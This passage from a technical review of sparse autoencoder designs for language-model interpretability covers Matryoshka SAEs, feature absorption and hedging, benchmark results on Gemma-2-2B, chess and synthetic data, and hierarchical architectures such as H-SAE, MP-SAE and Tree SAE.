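Bussmann and colleagues also tested the inner levels of the 36,864-latent Matryoshka SAE as separate, small dictionaries. The first two columns of this table are their figures, and the last is calculated from them by division.

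| Latents kept | Average number active per token | How often each newly added latent fires, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 22 | once in about 100 tokens |
| 4,608 | 25 | once in about 800 |
| 9,216 | 27 | once in about 2,300 |
| 18,432 | 29 | once in about 4,600 |
| 36,864 | 32 | once in about 6,100 |

The innermost latents fire roughly 60 times as often as the outermost ones. This is the desired pattern, since general features should fire more often than specific ones. But a latent can also fire often because it mixes several features that its level is too narrow to separate, a problem known as feature hedging.

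For comparison, the researchers trained five ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with the same widths and L0 values. The ordinary SAEs explained more variance and harmed the language model's predictions less. Their advantage in prediction was largest when the innermost level was compared with an ordinary SAE of the same size, and it shrank as more nested levels were used.

An inner level of a Matryoshka SAE reconstructs somewhat less well than a small dictionary trained separately, a penalty that the shortened vectors of Kusupati and colleagues did not have. Anyone who only needs a small dictionary that reconstructs well would therefore do better to train one separately. The comparison does not show which small dictionary has the better concepts.

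### How much do the latents overlap?

Absorption and composition are both visible in the decoder. In the example with a parent $p$ and a child $c$, the absorbed pair has the directions $p$ and $p + c$, whose cosine similarity is 0.71, while the true pair has a similarity of 0. So if nesting works as intended, the directions in a nested dictionary should be less similar to each other than those in a non-nested one.

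Bussmann and colleagues found this in two ways. In the main experiment, they averaged each latent's highest similarity to any other latent, and the average was substantially lower for Matryoshka SAEs than for the other designs. They also trained meta-SAEs on the decoders of the five inner levels and of the five matching BatchTopK SAEs. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many meta-latents as the dictionary had latents, with an average of four meta-latents active per latent.

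For the widest dictionaries, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. The BatchTopK figure increased with width, while the Matryoshka figure stayed about the same. This supports the absorption results and, unlike the labelled tests, doesn't depend on a list of concepts.

The difference is moderate, however, and 42% is a lot of shared structure. A lower figure isn't always better. A dictionary of random directions would score even lower, because random directions have almost nothing in common, but it would represent nothing. The comparison is informative only because both dictionaries also reconstruct the activations fairly well.

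Less overlap also makes it harder to see which latents are related. In an ordinary dictionary, the comma latent's direction contains the direction for punctuation, so a researcher can tell from the decoder that the two are related. If nesting removes the shared part, the researcher has to find the link from when the latents fire.

### Chess and Othello

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues devised two tests of dictionaries, using small language models trained only on records of chess or Othello games. The moves so far determine the board position, so researchers can list in advance the features to look for, such as a particular piece on a particular square. One test measures how well a researcher can reconstruct the board from the active latents. The other, called feature coverage, measures how closely individual latents match the predefined features.

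Bussmann and colleagues found no significant advantage for Matryoshka SAEs over ReLU, P-Annealing, Gated and TopK SAEs on either test. Each design tended to reach its best score at an L0 of up to 150, and in that range Matryoshka SAEs performed about as well as the others. At higher L0, they did slightly worse. The researchers plot scores only for the chess model.

They point out that the chess model's activations have just 512 entries. An L0 of 150 is nearly 30% of that, a much larger fraction than in any of the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries. This may explain why nesting did worse at high L0, but it doesn't explain why nesting failed to help at low L0.

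One possible reason is that the predefined features have little hierarchy. A knight on one square is not a special case of a knight on another, and if the list contains few general features with specific ones beneath them, there is little absorption for nesting to prevent. In that case, the result is compatible with the benefits found elsewhere but limits them to features that form hierarchies. Another possibility is that the tests aren't sensitive enough to distinguish between good dictionaries, since all the designs had similar best scores. Finally, the advantage on Gemma-2-2B may be partly due to the particular tests used there. The published scores aren't enough to choose between these explanations, but a version of the chess test with explicit parent features, such as "a knight anywhere on the kingside", would help.

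The advantage was also missing in another small model. In *SAEBench*, nested dictionaries did not have the lead on SCR for Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, that they had for Gemma-2-2B. *SAEBench* suggests that small models may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible for Pythia-160M but less convincing for the chess model, which needs to keep track of the board to predict legal moves.

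Bussmann and colleagues put more weight on Gemma-2-2B because it is closer to the models that people want to interpret. That is reasonable, but the board games provide better ground truth. People still chose which board properties to include, but they knew whether each one was present.

### Artificial data on a larger scale

*SynthSAEBench* also tests SAEs on data whose true features are known, and here nesting did help. It shares no authors with the Matryoshka paper, though Chanin is one of its two authors. The artificial data contain 16,384 features in only 768 dimensions, so the features overlap, unlike those in the 20-feature toy tree. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. Within a tree, a child can occur only with its parent, and at most one child of a parent can occur at a time. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, on the assumption that dictionaries for real models also have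 fewer latents than there are true features.

The researchers scored each latent as a detector of the true feature closest to it in direction. The F1 score combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects, and a perfect score is 1. Matryoshka SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88, the highest of the five designs, and their directions also matched the true features best, although their reconstruction was poor. The researchers trained five SAEs with different seeds at each L0, and for most designs the results barely varied between them.

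The lead largely held regardless of how common the features were, how strongly they were correlated and how deep the trees went. But on data where the strength of each feature varied widely, the directions of ordinary L1 SAEs matched the true features best.

In the benchmark, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. A loss of two percentage points in variance explained, as on Gemma-2-2B, is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has worse features.

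But an F1 score of 0.88 still leaves many errors, and probes trained on labelled examples from the same data averaged 0.97. The probes have an advantage because the labels specify which feature to find, so they cannot replace a dictionary for someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. For detecting a concept that one can already label, though, probes are the better tool, even on this data, which suits nesting because the researchers built in the hierarchy. The researchers say that nobody knows how much hierarchy a real language model has.

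### Adoption

Other work has started to use the Matryoshka SAE as the baseline to improve on. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of about the same width. Its method takes a core set of encoder directions from trained SAEs and freezes them while training the rest of a new nested dictionary. This improved results, particularly on absorption and RAVEL, but automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0. Evidently, a dictionary can score better at isolating chosen concepts while having latents that are harder to describe.

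The most prominent adopter of Matryoshka training is Google DeepMind, which used it for the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, covering every layer of the Gemma 3 models. According to the announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the company chose it because it helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and corrects certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. The team's post for researchers, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, specifically mentions feature absorption.

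Nesting was also useful for initializing the larger models in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) that span several layers and take a lot of compute to train from scratch. The researchers started these models from the first latents of the single-layer SAEs, an idea they got from the Matryoshka ordering. Combining the first latents from each layer produced many duplicates, so they skipped latents that closely resembled ones already chosen from an earlier layer.

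Adoption on this scale shows that the method works in practice for models of up to 27 billion parameters, but it is weaker evidence that nested features are better. Nanda is an author of the Matryoshka paper, *SAEBench* and the Gemma Scope 2 paper, so the decision to adopt the method did not come from an outside group. The Gemma Scope 2 paper's main evaluations of its SAEs cover reconstruction, how often latents fire and automated interpretability, none of which would detect absorption. McDougall and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and they list whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve feature splitting as an open problem.

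## Do the coarse levels learn clean general features?

Nesting keeps a general latent firing on cases that a specific latent would otherwise take over. But a latent can fire on the right inputs and still have the wrong direction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, argue that this happens whenever a dictionary is too narrow to have a separate latent for each of two correlated features. The latent for one feature then includes part of the other feature's direction, because that lowers the squared error. They call this feature hedging and expect it to be worst in the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE, because those levels are very narrow dictionaries.

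### Why a narrow level mixes features

In the earlier example, the input is a parent direction $p$ with probability 0.8 and $p + c$ with probability 0.2, and the inner level has a single latent, which pointed exactly along $p$. Suppose we now turn that latent by an angle $t$ towards the child $c$ and let it fire at whatever strength fits each input best. The squared error is $\sin^2 t$ on $p$ and $1 - \sin 2t$ on $p + c$, so the average error of the inner level is

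$$0.8 \sin^2 t + 0.2 (1 - \sin 2t)$$

This is lowest where $\tan 2t = 0.5$, at an angle of about 13 degrees. The error on $p$ rises from 0 to about 0.05, while the error on $p + c$ falls from 1 to about 0.55, and the average drops from 0.20 to 0.15. Squaring makes one large error raise the average more than several small ones, so accepting a small error on most inputs can lower the average if it reduces a large error on a few.

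If the child occurs in a fraction $q$ of the parent's cases, the best angle satisfies

$$\tan 2t = \frac{2q}{1 - q}$$

A child present in 5% of cases tilts the latent by 3 degrees, and one present in half of them tilts it by 32 degrees. The tilt is zero only if the child never occurs. An earlier post by the same researchers, *Feature hedging another way correlated features break SAEs*, derives an equivalent formula. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help. The child appears only when the latent is already firing, so the tilt never makes the latent fire more often.

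The outer level of a Matryoshka SAE reduces the tilt. If the second latent fires only on $p + c$, it can correct the first latent's error there. Only the first latent fires on $p$, so the full dictionary has an error of $0.8 \sin^2 t$. Adding this to the inner error reduces the best angle from 13 degrees to about 7. In the stop-gradient variant that Bussmann and colleagues tried, the outer levels do not affect the inner ones, so the angle would stay at 13 degrees. That may be one reason the variant did worse on several tests.

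Zhang and colleagues run into the same difficulty in their calculation for a parent with several children. The average input in their model contains the parent's direction and every child's private direction, so they need an extra assumption for the innermost latent to match the parent.

### Hedging and absorption compared

Both faults can arise from the same parent and child. Which one appears depends on whether the dictionary has room for both.

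| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Squared reconstruction error |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Change to the general latent | Its encoder row turns it off when the child is present | Its encoder row and decoder direction both gain part of the other feature |
| Gets worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |
| Relationship needed | Hierarchy | Any correlation |

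A researcher who narrows a dictionary to avoid absorption therefore gets more hedging.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated hedging with the smallest possible SAE, which has a single latent. Their artificial data contained two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, and the first was present in a quarter of the inputs. They varied how often the second feature occurred with and without the first.

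| Second feature's probability when the first is present / absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.2 (independent) | The first feature alone |
| 0.2 / 0 (hierarchy) | The first feature, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| 0.2 / 0.1 (positive correlation) | A mixture at a low L1 penalty, the first feature alone at a high one |
| 0.1 / 0.2 (negative correlation) | The first feature minus some of the second |

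The hierarchy has the same proportions as the worked example, and the measured ratio of a quarter is close to the predicted $\tan 13° \approx 0.24$. Inputs with neither feature don't affect the calculation. Negative correlation is a less obvious problem. For example, a latent for legal language might subtract a little of whatever rarely appears in legal texts, and raising the L1 penalty does not prevent this.

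With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features exactly in the two correlated cases, so the mixing there came from having too few latents. Even with independent features, though, the decoder's bias vector absorbed the second feature at a length of 0.2, which is that feature's probability of occurring. The bias behaves like a latent that is always on, so every feature is a special case of it.

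Hedging also occurs in the toy tree that Bussmann and colleagues used to show the benefits of nesting. The earlier post trained a Matryoshka SAE with levels of 3, 12 and 20 latents on data of this kind, which had 3 parent features, 9 children and 8 independent features. Each of the three innermost latents represented one parent but also contained components of that parent's children.

### Hedging in language models

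Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in language models indirectly. If a latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the first one. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained on another 250 million. As a control, they continued training a copy without the new latents on the same text. They then took the difference between each original latent's decoder direction and its counterpart in the copy, and projected it onto the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions. The hedging degree is the average size of this projection, minus the amount that 64 random directions would give. They used decoder directions because absorption would change an original latent's encoder row but not its decoder direction.

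Tests on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B covered widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, and it did not reach zero at any width. L0 and layer affected hedging much less than width did. The innermost levels of the Matryoshka SAEs in this literature have between 64 and 2,304 latents, well within this high-hedging range.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent learned to fire on links to CSS files, which set the visual style of web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly, but not only, to link CSS files. This is the kind of general and specific pair where one would expect hedging.

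The fall in hedging degree with width is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but one of 65,536 by only a tenth of a percent. In the wide dictionary, few old latents will be closely related to any of the new ones, so the hedging degree would fall with width even if every latent were equally mixed. The random baseline is also easy to exceed, because both the new latents and the changes in old ones will tend to follow the directions along which activations vary most.

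*Feature hedging another way correlated features break SAEs* avoids the first problem by reporting what share of the change in existing latents lies in the space of the new ones. The researchers grew a dictionary from 64 to 512 latents in steps of 64. The share was about 40–50%, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same size, and it fell as the dictionary grew. Together the experiments make a good case that latents in narrow dictionaries contain parts of missing features. But they all used ordinary SAEs. The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE may be cleaner than separate dictionaries of the same width, because the outer levels roughly halve the tilt in the worked example.

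### Reweighting the levels

The standard Matryoshka loss counts every level equally. Chanin and colleagues give each level $m$ its own weight $\beta_m$:

$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \beta_m \left( \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m \right) + \alpha L_{aux}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty, which BatchTopK makes unnecessary. If only the outermost level has weight, the result is an ordinary SAE, which is prone to absorption. Too much weight on the inner levels causes hedging. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder row and absorption subtracts some, so the researchers looked for a weight at which the two effects cancel.

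They first tried this on artificial data with one parent feature, present in 25% of inputs, and three child features, each present in 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The SAE had four latents, and its inner level consisted of the first latent alone. They started training from the correct solution to see which way the loss would pull it. With no weight on the inner level, the parent latent acquired negative components of all three children. When the inner level alone shaped the parent latent, it acquired positive components of all three. With an inner weight of 0.25, the SAE stayed almost exactly at the correct solution.

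The children in that test were equally common, which is unrealistic. The researchers then made them occur in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases. Even at the best weight they found, 0.17, the parent latent hedged slightly towards the most common child and the rarest child was slightly absorbed. A common child needs a lower weight than a rare one, so a single weight can't suit both.

The worked example suggests that even one child is enough to rule out a perfect weight. With weight $\beta$ on the inner level, the best angle satisfies

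$$\tan 2t = \frac{0.5 \beta}{1 + \beta}$$

which is zero only when $\beta$ is zero. But with the earlier charge of 0.1 per active latent, absorption gives the lower total loss once $\beta$ drops below about 0.11. At that point the latent is still tilted by about 1.4 degrees. No weighting removes both faults, although a well-chosen one can make the remainder small.

Chanin and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. They gave the outermost level a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by a fixed multiplier at each level inward. For each multiplier, they trained ten SAEs with different seeds. A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of about 0.32, did better than an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), and absorption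 remained low. Higher multipliers did better on spurious correlation removal (SCR). The researchers could not explain why this result differed from the TPP result, because the two metrics should measure the same thing.

Chanin's later audit found both of those tests unreliable, so the gains on probing and splitting are stronger evidence. They are still only indirect evidence about hedging, because neither probing nor splitting shows whether a coarse latent contains parts of its children. The researchers write that both problems remain, and suggest giving each latent its own weight in future work. Large releases have since used weighted levels. For example, *Beyond a Bag of Features* describes the loss behind the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries as a weighted sum over nested widths.

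### Changing the loss or the encoder

Since squaring the error causes the tilt, another remedy is to stop squaring it. In the worked example, the inner level's average unsquared error, for angles up to 45 degrees, is

$$0.6 \sin t + 0.2 \cos t$$

which is lowest at $t = 0$, where the latent matches the parent exactly. With other probabilities this loss can also have a second low point at the merged direction $p + c$, where training could get stuck. The earlier post therefore proposes snap loss, which trains with the squared error first, to bring each latent near its feature, and then switches to the unsquared error.

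Snap loss removed nearly all the hedging from the toy Matryoshka SAE. It stopped working in a larger toy model when the researchers made the correlated features more frequent. It also failed for a parent feature that never occurred without at least one of its 14 children. This second failure is worrying because many general concepts have the same structure. For example, every punctuation mark is a comma, a full stop or some other particular mark. On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained five SAEs with snap loss and five with squared error, and could not distinguish the two groups on any test. They concluded that hedging in real models is either too large for snap loss to fix or too small to notice, but the tests could not establish which.

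Setting L0 too low can also cause hedging. The post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* trains a toy SAE on the sum of two losses, one computed with few active latents and one with more. With a suitable balance between the losses, the SAE recovered all its true features.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) favours matching pursuit, which subtracts each chosen latent's contribution before choosing the next. In its toy experiments, Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption only in some runs, and did so by introducing negative correlations between features at the same level. These correlations probably come from hedging. If the parent latent contains a little of every child, the latent for the one child present in an input has to cancel the traces of its siblings. The earlier post also found such negative components, which disappeared when snap loss removed the hedging.

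Matching pursuit recovered these small hierarchies perfectly. Its weak results in *SynthSAEBench* seem to come from the overlap between that benchmark's features. As the overlap grew, its reconstruction improved but its latents matched the true features less well, so it was fitting the overlap.

Two of the three researchers who studied hedging built that benchmark in 2026, and they consider hedging in its narrow SAEs an unsolved problem. When they strengthened the correlations between features, the SAEs explained more variance but detected individual features slightly less well, as expected from hedging. Matryoshka SAEs still performed best on those data, so the benefit of nesting there outweighed the harm from hedging in the inner levels.

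### Very frequent latents

Dense latents, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and often have no readable meaning, could also make the coarse levels less clean. They can reduce the error at every level, so one would expect training to place them near the front of a Matryoshka dictionary. In the 36,864-latent dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues, an average of 22 of the innermost 2,304 latents were active per token. At most about 220 of them could therefore be dense, but the average doesn't show how many were.

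Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense latents in ordinary SAEs, mostly for Gemma-2-2B. To test whether SAE training creates these latents, they removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents did not have this effect. So the dense latents reflect something in the model's activations.

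Many of these latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that each pair represents positions along one line. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words, and some in the last layers affect how certain the model is about the next token. These features are general in that they apply to almost any text, but a reader would struggle to recognise them from their top activating passages.

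One pair at layer 12 seems to change its meaning from text to text. In one passage, its two latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another they separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model along each direction and had a language model judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. The judge was undecided in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 71% when they came from other passages. The latents may mark whichever topic is current, in which case no fixed description would fit them.

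Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even where the signal is real, the individual latents may be arbitrary. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that the space spanned by very frequent latents is stable across random seeds but the latents themselves are not. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that nesting alone does not guarantee the same features from one training run to the next.

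Public dictionaries now make these latents easier to examine in nested SAEs. The release post *A bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* provides SAEs for every residual-stream layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-1B. Their inner levels are narrower than those of Bussmann and colleagues to make the most frequent features easier to study, but narrower levels are also more prone to hedging. The release includes Gemma-2-2B versions with and without snap loss.

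## Can parent and child features be built into the architecture?

A Matryoshka SAE does not record which fine latents belong under which coarse ones. Some newer designs store these links in the dictionary itself and let a child latent fire only when its parent does. Another design leaves the latents unlinked and changes how the encoder selects them, which is intended to make each new latent refine what the earlier ones have explained.

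### How a model might represent "corgi"

The case for building in a hierarchy rests partly on research on the geometry of concepts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied how a language model represents categories such as "animal", which have members but no natural opposite. By their account, a simple category forms a simplex, a triangle generalised to more dimensions, with one corner for each member, and the direction for a general concept is perpendicular to the differences between its members. They checked this on Google's Gemma model with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into hierarchies of meaning.

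The vector for a specific concept is then a sum:

$$\text{corgi} = \text{dog} + (\text{corgi} \mid \text{dog})$$

The last term is the contextual part, which separates corgis from other dogs. The contextual parts of all the breeds lie in one low-dimensional subspace. This is the same structure as in the earlier example, with "dog" as the parent $p$ and the contextual part as the child $c$.

The right angles may be weak evidence about language models, though. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that both results are trivially true in spaces with thousands of dimensions, because almost any two unrelated directions there are nearly perpendicular and almost any small set of points forms a simplex. They found the same right angles and shapes when they replaced the trained vectors with random ones.

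*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) defends a different version of the claim, deriving the geometry from how often words appear near one another in text. It predicts that the directions along which word vectors vary most will separate broad branches of WordNet first and narrower branches later. This held for word2vec, an older method of turning words into vectors, and for large language models. There is no reason to expect this order in random vectors, so the hierarchy seems real, but it does not require exact right angles.

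Another limit is that Park and colleagues examined only the unembedding, the model's last step, which has one vector for each token the model can produce. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that their method can't handle entities whose names take several tokens, such as Babe Ruth, and extends the question to intermediate layers. Researchers mostly train SAEs on intermediate layers, so the geometry of the unembedding is a reason to try a hierarchical dictionary but doesn't show that one will fit those layers' activations.

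### A small dictionary inside each latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the sum into an architecture, the hierarchical SAE (H-SAE). Two of the four researchers had also worked on the geometry paper. The top level of an H-SAE is an ordinary TopK SAE. Each top-level latent has its own small SAE, with either 16 children in a four-dimensional subspace or 64 children in an eight-dimensional one.

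To process an activation $x$, the top-level encoder first picks the $k$ parents that fire most strongly (32 in the experiments). For each of them, a matrix $\Pi^{down}_j$ projects $x$ into the parent's subspace. The small SAE keeps only its strongest child there, and a second matrix $\Pi^{up}_j$ projects the result back:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \left( z_j d_j + \Pi^{up}_j \, \text{SAE}_j(\Pi^{down}_j x) \right)$$

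The first term is the parent's contribution, its strength $z_j$ times its direction $d_j$, and the second is the child's. An inactive parent's small SAE never runs, so "corgi" cannot fire without "dog". This also saves a lot of computation. With 16,000 parents and four-dimensional subspaces, the projections need about 1.6% as many multiplications as the top-level encoder and make 256,000 children available.

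The loss is

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \beta \|x - \hat{x}^{high}\|^2 + \lambda_1 L_{ortho} + \lambda_2 L_{sparse}$$

where $\hat{x}^{high}$ is the reconstruction from the parents alone and $\beta$ is 0.1. $L_{sparse}$ is a small L1 penalty on both levels. $L_{ortho}$ penalises overlap between one parent's encoder row and another parent's decoder direction, which should discourage duplicate parents. Muchane and colleagues are unsure whether it does, but it kept the share of dead latents well under 1%. When they removed either penalty in a smaller test, they saw no obvious change in how readable the latents were.

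The term with $\beta$ matters more, because a gate alone does not make a parent meaningful. The "dog" parent could fire faintly on corgis, just enough to switch on a child whose direction contains both $p$ and $c$. The reconstruction would still be exact, but the parent would contribute almost nothing to it. The $\beta$ term penalizes this arrangement because, as in a Matryoshka SAE, the parents must also reconstruct the input by themselves.

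The H-SAE thus has a nested loss with one inner level, which has a tenth of the usual weight. In the worked example on hedging, that weight tilts the parent towards its child by only about 1.3 degrees, compared with 7 at full weight. A weight this low would not have prevented absorption in an ungated dictionary, but the H-SAE's gate rules it out between a parent and its own child. The gate doesn't prevent absorption between two parents, so if "short" gets its own top-level latent, that latent can still fire in place of "starts with S".

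### What the H-SAE learned

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The activations came from the openings of Wikipedia articles, with about half the tokens in English and the rest in 128 other languages. They compared the H-SAEs with TopK SAEs of several widths trained on the same data.

The H-SAEs reconstructed the activations much better, and the language model also predicted text better from their reconstructions. An H-SAE with 64 children per parent matched a standard SAE that took four times as much computation. Part of the gain probably comes from using more latents. Both designs choose 32 top-level latents per token, but the H-SAE can add up to 32 children, which can double its L0. The children add less information than this doubling suggests, because picking one child out of 16 conveys only 4 bits, while picking one latent out of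 16,000 conveys about 14. Many children also contribute almost nothing. In an H-SAE trained on Gemma's unembedding vectors, the parent for "king" fired at about 0.5 on the word "Queen", while its child stayed within 0.005 of zero.

On the first-letter test, the H-SAEs had less absorption than the TopK SAEs, and their absorption grew more slowly with width. No comparison included a Matryoshka SAE, so the experiments show that the full H-SAE design outperforms a flat dictionary, but not whether the gate and the small SAEs add anything beyond what a nested loss achieves alone.

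Muchane and colleagues also tested for redundant latents. Ordinary SAEs often have one latent for an English full stop and another for a French one, although language models share many features across languages. The researchers took 1,000 English passages, translated them into French, Spanish and German with a Google model, and recorded the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. They reported how many latents differed between languages, which the table converts to the average number, out of eight, that two languages shared.

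| Languages | H-SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English and Spanish | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| English and German | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| French and Spanish | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| French and German | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Spanish and German | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The H-SAE shares more latents in every pair, by a little less than one. If the eight latents are all parents, the children may encode some of the difference between languages instead. That would still be tidier, with one parent latent for full stops and children that specify the language.

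The published examples look like hierarchies of mixed kinds. A parent feature for marriage has children for engagement, divorce and marriage itself. A parent for airports has children for American airports, airport size and the word "airport". A parent for the San Francisco Bay Area has a child for Stanford. Only some of these children are kinds of their parent, as a corgi is a kind of dog, since divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is a place within the Bay Area. The architecture requires only that a child help reconstruct inputs on which its parent fires, and a related topic, a part or an attribute can do that.

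The H-SAE also does not enforce the geometry that inspired it. Its equation adds a child's contribution to its parent's, as Park and colleagues describe, but no constraint keeps the two perpendicular. In tests on unembedding vectors, Muchane and colleagues got coherent latents only after changing the geometry by rescaling the vectors so that they varied equally in every direction. They suggest that replacing the ordinary squared distance in the loss could make dictionaries much easier to interpret.

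### Choosing latents one at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* starts from the same geometry but adds no links between latents. Its MP-SAE replaces the usual encoder with matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing. An ordinary encoder computes all the latents' activations at once from the same vector. An MP-SAE picks a latent, subtracts its contribution, and picks the next one by looking only at the remainder. If $r_0$ is the input minus the bias vector and every direction $d_j$ has length 1, step $t$ is

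$$j_t = \arg\max_j \; d_j \cdot r_{t-1}$$

$$r_t = r_{t-1} - (d_{j_t} \cdot r_{t-1}) \, d_{j_t}$$

The training loss is the ordinary reconstruction error $\|r_T\|^2$, the squared length of the remainder after $T$ steps. The encoder and decoder use the same directions.

Each remainder is exactly perpendicular to the latent just chosen, so the next latent has to capture something new. The remainder need not be perpendicular to latents chosen earlier, although in practice it nearly was. Because the remainder depends on all the previous choices, an MP-SAE can detect some features that no single encoder row could detect from the original activation.

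The property that this procedure is meant to capture is conditional orthogonality. Give every feature a level $\ell$ in a hierarchy. A dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if

$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j)$$

One possible condition is that features at different levels must have perpendicular directions, while features at the same level can overlap by any amount. The usual assumption behind SAEs is that all directions are nearly perpendicular, regardless of level. The full vector for "corgi" contains "dog", so to meet the new condition, the "corgi" latent has to represent only the contextual part, which is what remains when "dog" is removed.

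Taken literally, the condition is very demanding. It applies even to unrelated features at different levels, such as "dog" and a kind of apple. If the coarse features spanned the whole activation space, no direction would be left for the finer ones, so a network with more coarse features than dimensions would be unlikely to satisfy the condition exactly.

The synthetic test used a version of the 20-feature tree from the Matryoshka paper, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Each input contained exactly one parent and at most one of its children. The researchers then made features at the same level increasingly similar. At similarities of 0 and 0.3, the MP-SAE recovered the dictionary and the active features exactly. At 0.6, it recovered only part of the similarity. At 0.9, all the designs did badly, but the MP-SAE still kept the levels separate, though it lost similarity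 within them. Ordinary SAEs preserved some of the similarity within a level but mixed parents with children.

These conditions suited matching pursuit. The data had no noise and only 20 features in 20 dimensions, and the encoder could keep adding latents until the residual was close to zero. The other SAEs had to average 1.36 active latents, which was the true average for the data.

Most tests on real networks involve vision. On four image models, including CLIP, MP-SAEs explained more variance than other SAEs at the same sparsity. Their error also kept falling when users let more latents fire than in training, while a TopK SAE's error could rise. On joint embeddings of images and captions, ordinary SAEs mostly learned latents that fire only on images or only on captions, while MP-SAEs learned many that fire on both. This may be because the early steps remove whatever is specific to images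 or to text.

The MP-SAE's dictionary contained more overlapping directions than the others, but the latents that fired together on an input overlapped less. A preliminary test on a small TinyStories model gave the same result. These results are consistent with similar latents acting as alternatives to one another, but they don't show that one latent is the parent of another. No test on real activations checked for a hierarchy. The researchers present the MP-SAE as a tool for studying a particular structure, not as a better SAE, and warn that it may not suit features without levels.

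### Assigning parents during training

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, return to explicit links. A Tree SAE divides its latents into levels and stores one parent for each latent. The parent can come from any earlier level, or it can be an imaginary root that is always on, which leaves the latent free to fire by itself. If $a(i)$ is the parent of latent $i$ and $f_i$ its ordinary activation, the gated activation is

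$$f^*_i(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } a(i) \text{ is the root} \\ f_i(x) & \text{if } f^*_{a(i)}(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

So a latent on the fourth level may be able to fire only if a whole chain of ancestors also fires. The main loss is the Matryoshka loss, with the tree's levels as the nested levels. To reduce dead latents, Cao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss, which they can apply to each level separately. They call the Tree SAE the first SAE to model a hierarchy directly, but the H-SAE had already done so with a fixed set of children per parent. They did not compare the Tree SAE with the H-SAE in their tests.

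Gating creates a new way for latents to die, because a child whose parent hardly ever fires gets almost no training, however useful it might be elsewhere. Cao and colleagues therefore reassign dead children during training. They define a parent's capacity, $C_p$, as the total loss on all the inputs where it fires. If the parent has $k_p$ children, each child's share is $C_p / k_p$. The algorithm chooses the numbers of children to make the smallest share as large as possible, which it can do by assigning each child in turn to the parent where its share would be largest.

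For example, suppose four children must be divided between two parents with capacities of 12 and 5. The first parent's capacity per child is 12 with one child, 6 with two and 4 with three, while the second's is 5 with one. The first therefore gets three children and the second gets one. Only latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens move. Reassignment happens every 3,000 training steps at first and less often later. Halfway through training, any latents that are still dead move to the root, where they can fire without a parent.

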